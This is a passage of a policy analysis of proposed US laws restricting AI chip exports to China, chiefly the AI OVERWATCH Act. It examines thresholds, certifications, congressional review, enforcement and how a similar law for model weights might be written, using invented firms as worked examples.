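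Access to license records will change less, because Meeks already had the right to see them. But he, unlike the Republicans, will have the votes to publish them. The new chairmen can also send CBW Act requests, a power the minority lacks. A Global Magnitsky request will still need a Republican signature. In the Senate, 56 Democrats could reject a nominee, which would give them more influence over who runs BIS than any hold.

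If every member voted, the new Democratic majorities would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Enough Republicans might be angry about Nvidia to provide those votes for some chip measures, but members tend to side with their party's President once he has taken a position. Members of both parties have therefore tried to put chip restrictions into the annual defense authorization bill, which Presidents are reluctant to veto.

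## How far a mandatory chip statute would narrow discretion

Congress is close to writing into law some of the limits on chip exports that the Commerce Department now sets and changes on its own. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of AI chips to China and a few other adversaries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would start with negotiations to get allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It would then direct the administration to apply American controls to those sales.

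None of the three had become law by December 5, 2026. Two days earlier Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, had approved adding them to the annual defense authorization bill, according to Bloomberg's Eastland. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this, and people familiar with the talks said the negotiators had made few changes. Congress had not released the final text. Both houses still had to pass the package and send it to President Trump, but Congress had passed such a bill every year for about half a century.

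In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2. In July, Senate sponsors got all three bills into the Senate's draft of the defense bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats then blocked debate on that draft because of its cost and the fighting with Iran, while the House passed its own defense bill by 219 votes to 206. Lau and colleagues write that the autumn scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the chip measures new momentum.

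Representative Brian Mast introduced the original AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, on December 18, 2025. The provisions below come from that text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2025), except where a later version differs.

### Which chips and buyers the bill covers

H.R. 6875 defines the chips it covers partly by their total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000. The bill covers any data center chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also covers lower-scoring chips if their performance is high for their area, and chips with very fast memory or connections. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, thinks the memory criterion may cover Nvidia's H20, which probably falls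 below the processing thresholds.

The bill separately covers everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the Commerce Control List. Commerce could rewrite those entries, but a chip that met the numerical tests would still need a license. Commerce also couldn't remove that requirement by changing how it calculates a chip's scores, because the bill fixes the method as it stood on December 15, 2025.

One of the bill's exclusions, for chips "not designed or marketed for use in data centers", is much less precise. It exempts gaming hardware, but a company has some control over how it markets a product, so officials would have to decide when the marketing is believable.

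The part of the definition that covers buyers leaves less to argue about. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern, and it covers any buyer that has its headquarters in one of them or whose ultimate parent does. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore counts. The executive branch doesn't have to find that China is a threat, just as it didn't have to make a finding about TikTok.

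### One application under H.R. 6875

Suppose the original bill became law on January 4, 2027. Tarrow, an invented American chipmaker, already has a license to sell 10,000 of its T9 chips to Lanhe Cloud, an invented company in Shanghai. The T9 scores 8,000.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Automatic, duty or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Tarrow's existing license ends | Automatic |
| January 4 | Commerce must require an individual license for any new sale | Duty |
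| January 11 | Tarrow applies again, and Commerce checks whether the bill covers the T9 | Arithmetic on the score, judgment on the data center exclusion |
| January 25 | Commerce denies the application because Congress has not received a required strategy | Duty |
| March 1 | The Secretary of Commerce sends the strategy to Congress | Duty without a date; officials judge when it is ready |
| March 15 | The freeze on licenses ends | Automatic |
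| March 16 | Tarrow applies a third time | Tarrow's choice |
| April 12 | The Under Secretary sends two committees the application and three certifications | Duty to send them before approving; judgment on what they state |
| May 12 | Commerce may issue the license if Congress has not enacted a resolution against it | Automatic waiting period, then judgment |

The first step, ending every existing license, would have the largest immediate effect. It would cancel whatever remained of the approvals Commerce had granted by May 2026, which covered almost 880,000 chips, without any official having to revoke them.

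Commerce could not weaken the second step by issuing a general license for a whole class of sales. Its regulations normally achieve the same result through license exceptions. The bill does not mention these exceptions, but its command that Commerce "shall require a license" leaves little room for one that removes the requirement.

Most of the judgment comes in April. To approve the sale, the Under Secretary must certify that:

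- the sale has enforceable ways to ensure that Lanhe has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly
- it will not reduce the supply of such chips to Americans, and there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand
- it will not reduce America's advantage over China in total installed computing power

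Read literally, the last condition is almost impossible to meet. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 20, the American lead would be 5 to 1. Selling China one more unit would cut it to about 4.8 to 1. The Under Secretary could certify the sale only by finding that such a small change was not "adverse", or that Lanhe would otherwise have installed equally powerful chips from someone else.

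The condition on military use is nearly as hard to certify. Khawam cites researchers at the Center for a New American Security, who found "significant verification challenges" in the weaker safeguards of BIS's January 2026 rule, because buyers can move chips after the chips enter China. An honest official could seldom sign the certification, though one determined to approve the sale could distort the facts, a temptation President Clinton complained of in 1998. The committees would at least receive the analysis behind each certification and any separate assessment by the Director of National Intelligence.

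Congress would also have less than 30 days to stop the sale, because it must enact its resolution before the waiting period ends and the President may take ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. In Tarrow's case, the two houses would have to send the President the resolution by April 29, 17 days after receiving the application, to leave a single day for overriding a veto on May 11. Congress could still pass a law against the sale later, but Tarrow might have shipped by then.

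The bill never requires Commerce to approve anything. Even with all three certifications, the Under Secretary could deny Tarrow's application for a reason the bill does not mention.

### Delay that prolongs the ban

A late report under INKSNA postpones the penalty, because State cannot sanction a company until it has named that company to Congress. Under H.R. 6875, delay would instead prolong the restriction, because Commerce would have to deny every covered application until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy. If the Secretary sent it on September 1 instead of March 1, the denials would continue until September 15, and Tarrow would lose six more months of sales. An administration that wanted to allow chip sales would have a strong reason to finish the strategy.

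Because the strategy has no deadline, the administration still has a good deal of control. It could extend the freeze indefinitely by never finishing the strategy if it opposed the sales. If it favored them, it could send Congress a thin document the day after enactment and begin approving licenses about a month and a half later, after also waiting out the 30-day notice period.

The bill does set minimum contents for the strategy. The strategy must cover the security effects of chip sales and include an intelligence assessment of China's own chip production in fiscal year 2026. It must also determine whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its efforts to make its own, though nobody has to approve any of the strategy's conclusions.

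The Senate version also calls for production figures for fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. If the assessment had to use actual figures, Commerce could not complete the strategy before October, and the freeze would last until then. Officials who wanted to finish sooner would presumably use forecasts.

Another provision has a similar effect, although it sets a deadline. Within 90 days of enactment, Commerce must seek public comment and write rules for designating "trusted" American companies, which could then install chips they own and control in most other countries without the usual licenses. Commerce cannot designate any company until it writes those rules, so American cloud companies would have to keep applying for licenses in the meantime. They would have the money and motive to complain about a delay, unlike the general public, which loses out when the State Department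 is late with a sanctions report.

### How the later versions changed the bill

By January 2026 the House committee had added a stricter rule for the most powerful chips. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced in April, kept that rule but dropped the resolution for blocking individual sales. In June, Mast restored the resolution in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered for the House defense bill.

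| Provision | H.R. 6875, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center chips that score 21,000 or more | Commerce may license them after the freeze | Commerce must deny every license | Commerce must deny every license |
| Data center chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, that score 4,800 or more | Commerce may license them after the freeze | Commerce must deny every license | Commerce must deny every license |
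| Applications during the freeze | Commerce must deny them | Commerce must deny them within one business day | Commerce must deny them within one business day |
| Joint resolution to block one sale | Yes, with faster procedures in both houses | No provision | Yes, without the faster procedures |
| Earliest date Commerce may change the thresholds | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

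The ban on chips scoring above 21,000 would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not its H200, which scores about 16,000. The rule for newer chips is meant to stop companies from designing products that fall just under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Commerce could license Tarrow's T9 after the freeze if Tarrow first marketed it in 2025, but would have to refuse a license for the same chip if Tarrow first marketed it in 2026.

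Both 2026 texts also require certification that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports the military or intelligence services of a country of concern. This is easier to check than a promise about the future, since one intelligence report could contradict it, but it could also discourage officials from searching thoroughly for such information.

The version that entered the Senate's draft defense bill in July restored some of this discretion. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. For less advanced chips, Commerce would certify that a sale does not undermine American supply, divert manufacturing capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or help unauthorized people gain remote access. These conditions resemble those in BIS's January rule. An official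 could honestly certify many more sales under them than under the original conditions, especially the one on America's lead in computing power.

*Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, describes the 18 months as a cut from two years. The April bill's ban had no end date, so "two years" probably refers to how long Commerce would have had to wait after sending the strategy before it could change the thresholds. Under that bill, a strategy sent in March 2027 would have locked the thresholds until March 2029, after Trump leaves office. If the 18 months run from enactment in December 2026, the ban ends in June 2028 and he regains the decision with about seven months left in his term.

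The December text reportedly keeps a ban of at least 18 months. It also limits the rental of chips in overseas data centers, and *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House added provisions on that subject. Those limits could settle whether BIS had authority for part of its November rule.

### Location checks and allied equipment

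The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location tracker or an inventory monitoring system for exported advanced chips. According to The Standard, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

A draft that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 gave Commerce one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 amendment instead starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026; Mast's amendment has the same title).

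An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, which is a good technical reason to study the mechanisms first. But Commerce has more room to delay when it must only assess the mechanisms than when it must require them. Delay favors exporters, because they can ship chips without trackers until Commerce writes the rule. Congress could reverse this by forbidding exports of covered chips without an approved mechanism after a fixed date, so that a late rule would stop sales.

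Nvidia has since weakened its own technical objection. On November 30, 2026, it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of Nvidia processors for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although a chipmaker's requirement for some of its customers isn't the same as a legal requirement for every exporter.

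The MATCH Act would give American officials a period to negotiate with key allies, after which the administration would have to impose controls on foreign companies' sales. This is stricter than BIS's usual practice of waiting for supplier groups, where a single unwilling member could let the control on geospatial imagery software expire. How strict the Act is in practice will depend on its final wording, especially on who decides whether an ally has done enough. If the President decides, a weak promise could suffice, as Japan's did for Secretary Baldrige in the whaling dispute.

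Negotiators have already relaxed one provision of the bill. An earlier version would have barred companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the December version would let them do so with American permission. This licensing requirement would leave BIS discretion over work that keeps Chinese chip factories running.

### Who has to act to stop a sale

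H.R. 6875 lets a sale go ahead if Congress does nothing for 30 days. This procedure is based on the arms sales law. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law, none of which blocked a sale.

H.R. 5022, another House bill, would require Congress to approve each sale, so a sale would be blocked if Congress did not act. Under H.R. 6875, the sale would go ahead, and opponents would need two thirds of both houses to stop Tarrow's chips over a President's veto. H.R. 5022 would let a majority in either house block the sale by voting against it, or a leader block it by never scheduling the vote. *Chadha* would not be an obstacle, because approval by both houses and the President is ordinary lawmaking.

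Requiring Congress to approve each sale would be hard to administer. The H200 approvals reportedly covered about two dozen Chinese companies, and each sale could have needed a vote in both houses. Members would have to judge technical conditions and intelligence about buyers that few would have time to read. Companies would lobby for each vote, and an unrelated dispute over the Senate's schedule could block a sale. For chips that Congress never wants sold to China, a ban defined by a numerical threshold would achieve the same result without a vote on each sale. For other chips, requiring approval would shift discretion from the executive to Congress.

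Khawam argues that the formal vote matters less than the informal review before it. In arms sales, the State Department usually gives committees 20 to 40 days of confidential notice before the statutory review period begins. Members ask questions, and the department can change or withdraw a sale without a public fight. Neither the arms sales law nor the chip bill requires this early notice. Khawam doubts that the custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the bill. The State Department's decision to bypass a committee hold on $8 billion in arms for Israel in February 2025 supports his view.

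### The wording that does the work

Whether a chip law binds officials depends heavily on its verbs. The GAIN AI Act, which Banks sponsored in 2025, included a statement that it "should be the policy" of the United States to deny licenses for chips scoring 4,800 or more (U.S. Congress, 2025). The threshold matches the one in H.R. 6875, but a statement of policy does not require anyone to deny a license. The bill's binding requirement, to serve American customers first, was in a separate section. A June amendment on chipmaking equipment from the House Rules Committee (2026) likewise states that the United States "should continue to update its export controls", which would not require Commerce to act.

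A measurable trigger gives officials less to interpret than a phrase such as "material contribution". An engineer outside the government can calculate a T9's score from its published specifications. Companies can design around numerical limits, and the April bill's rule for newer chips is a sensible response. The bills also cover products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones, which catches more evasion but gives officials back some discretion.

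The bills rely less on deadlines. They fix the length of the notice period and allow 90 days for the rules on trusted companies, but they set no deadline for the strategy. That is tolerable while the freeze lasts, because delay keeps in place the restriction Congress wants. A firm deadline matters much more for a location tracking rule, because delay would postpone the requirement.

H.R. 6875 contains neither a waiver like those in sanctions laws nor an emergency exception like the one Secretary Pompeo used for arms sales in 2019. Khawam sees no plausible emergency that would require the United States to rush AI chips to China, Russia or Iran, and it is hard to think of one. However, the certifications partly take the place of a waiver, because the looser they are, the more easily Commerce can approve a sale without a waiver.

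Commerce would need a majority vote of the Operating Committee to change the thresholds, whereas the chair alone can settle an ordinary licensing dispute. Four departments would vote, so Commerce would need the support of two others. This would slow a Commerce Secretary who wanted to loosen the rules quickly, but all four departments answer to the President, who could tell them how to vote. The 2026 texts add 30 days' consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and a condition that the change have "no adverse impact" on national security.

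Congress can also make the finding itself, as it did for Turkey's missiles. The chip bill does so by listing countries, although such findings can go out of date. The original bill named Venezuela only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", and the April version dropped the country. The April version instead let the Secretary of State add countries from the existing arms embargo list, which restored some discretion, but only to widen the ban.

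### The case against a mandatory law

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States keeps more influence if Chinese AI systems run on American chips. On this view, strict controls help China's Huawei and Cambricon gain customers and cost American companies the revenue. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that described AI OVERWATCH as an attack on presidential authority.

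Nvidia also opposed the bill. In 2025 it had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill, and Huang called the act "detrimental" to the United States. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Huang said he did not recall making the remark or know the details of the bill. That week Nvidia signaled that it was open to government limits on exports to adversaries. The shift may be sincere, but Nvidia had little support left in Congress by then.

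Sacks's commercial argument has some force for chips that China can nearly match. It is weaker for Blackwells, which the President has repeatedly said China should not have. Khawam reports that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and hesitated over the H200, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers. If China limits its dependence on American chips whatever Washington allows, selling more of them won't give the United States much influence.

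The diplomatic objection is stronger. A President negotiating with Beijing may want to offer chip licenses in return for something else, and a ban would prevent that. Future Presidents might face a different China or a different technology and still be bound by thresholds from 2026. Khawam warns that such bans can outlast their reasons because repealing a law is hard. He would prefer to subject even the most advanced chips to notice and review, with no emergency waiver.

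The strict export rules for commercial satellites, which cost American manufacturers sales abroad, are a good example of that danger. Congress ordered them in 1998 over concerns about China and did not restore the President's power to relax them for most satellites until January 2013. An 18-month ban largely avoids that problem because it expires, unlike the satellite law. The MATCH Act creates a different, diplomatic problem because it would apply American rules to companies in allied countries. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has good reason to resist.

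The sponsors reply to Sacks that they are enacting the President's own policy. When Banks introduced the Senate bill, he said it would "bolster President Trump's national security strategy" (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). That answers the complaint about policy but not the one about the President's power, since he cannot abandon a statute as he can his own policy. The bill is meant to impose that limit. Congress had no part in the decision to restrict the H20 in 2025 or in the reversal that followed.

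Mast accused Nvidia's Huang of fighting to sell "millions of advanced AI chips" to Chinese military companies and offered to debate him. FDD Action (2026), which supports the Senate bill, notes that the bill would also speed exports to allies by trusted American companies. A fixed ban can help in negotiations too, because a President who cannot legally license Blackwells can tell Beijing so and turn to other subjects.

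The constitutional objection looks weak. Khawam notes that Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949 and that the President's authority over them comes mainly from such statutes. By November 2026 the White House was giving technical advice on the MATCH Act and adding text to AI OVERWATCH, though according to The Korea Times, the White House had endorsed none of the bills.

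### What non-enforcement could still undo

Commerce could disobey the ban by issuing a license for a chip that scores above the limit. H.R. 6875 would place its new section in Part I of ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would presumably apply to it. A competitor would then have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. That would be easier than under present law. Brightwater, the hypothetical cloud company that challenged a chip license, needed a leaked memorandum to prove that Commerce had conceded a material contribution to missiles. It would need only the license and the chip's specifications to prove that a Blackwell license violated the ban. It would still have to show an injury, and it might not learn of the license in time.

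Commerce might instead announce that it would not penalize companies that shipped without a license. As with TikTok, the promise would not change the law. ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation, and a new administration could seek civil penalties for shipments up to five years old. A license would protect an exporter better than a promise, because it is an official statement that the shipment is legal. But a company as well advised as Nvidia would struggle to claim that it reasonably relied on a license the statute required Commerce to deny.

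The President could also revive former Attorney General Bondi's theory and declare that a ban on chip sales interferes with his conduct of foreign policy. The theory is no stronger for chips than it was for TikTok. But a court could reject it only if someone brought a case, and the exporter and its customer would have little reason to sue because both would want the sale.

Commerce is more likely to neglect enforcement than to defy the statute openly. H.R. 6875 does not require BIS to investigate smuggling or punish a particular share of violations, and it gives BIS no additional staff. Commerce could deny every Chinese application on time and still take no action on a case like Megaspeed's for a year. Reliable tracking would help by giving Congress and the public evidence that is harder to ignore, if someone outside Commerce could see it.

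### What a law on model weights would have to define

A similar law for AI models would be harder to write, because no number describes a model as well as processing performance describes a chip. BIS's abandoned control relied on the amount of computing used in training. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss a larger number of dangerous models each year. Congress could instead use test results, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It would then need to name the test and the official who runs it, which would bring back much of the discretion that a numerical threshold removes.

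The law would also have to say which versions of a model it covers. A company can compress a model, retrain it for a special purpose or use its answers to train a smaller one. If the ban covered only the original file, a developer could change the weights slightly and export the new version. A ban on every model derived from the original might cover a small company's product without the company knowing it.

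Congress would also have to define an export. Sending a model's weights to a server in Shanghai is clearly an export, and letting a Chinese engineer open the file in California could be one. Answering a customer's question over the internet is much less clearly an export, and that was the issue in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties demanded the legal basis for the order. Commerce rescinded the order but stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". A statute could settle whether Commerce has that right.

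Default outcomes would matter more for weights than for chips. If Congress ended Tarrow's license after 4,000 of its 10,000 chips had shipped, Lanhe would never receive the other 6,000. But if Lanhe already had a copy of a model's weights, it could make as many more as it liked, and neither ending the license nor imposing a penalty would undo the transfer. The law would therefore have to forbid the transfer until an official had approved it.

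Publishing model weights online is the hardest case. If a law did not treat this as an export, a developer could lawfully give everyone, including buyers in China, a model that it could not lawfully sell to those buyers. Treating it as an export would restrict open models that researchers and companies in friendly countries use every day, and publishers would very likely challenge the law as a limit on free speech.
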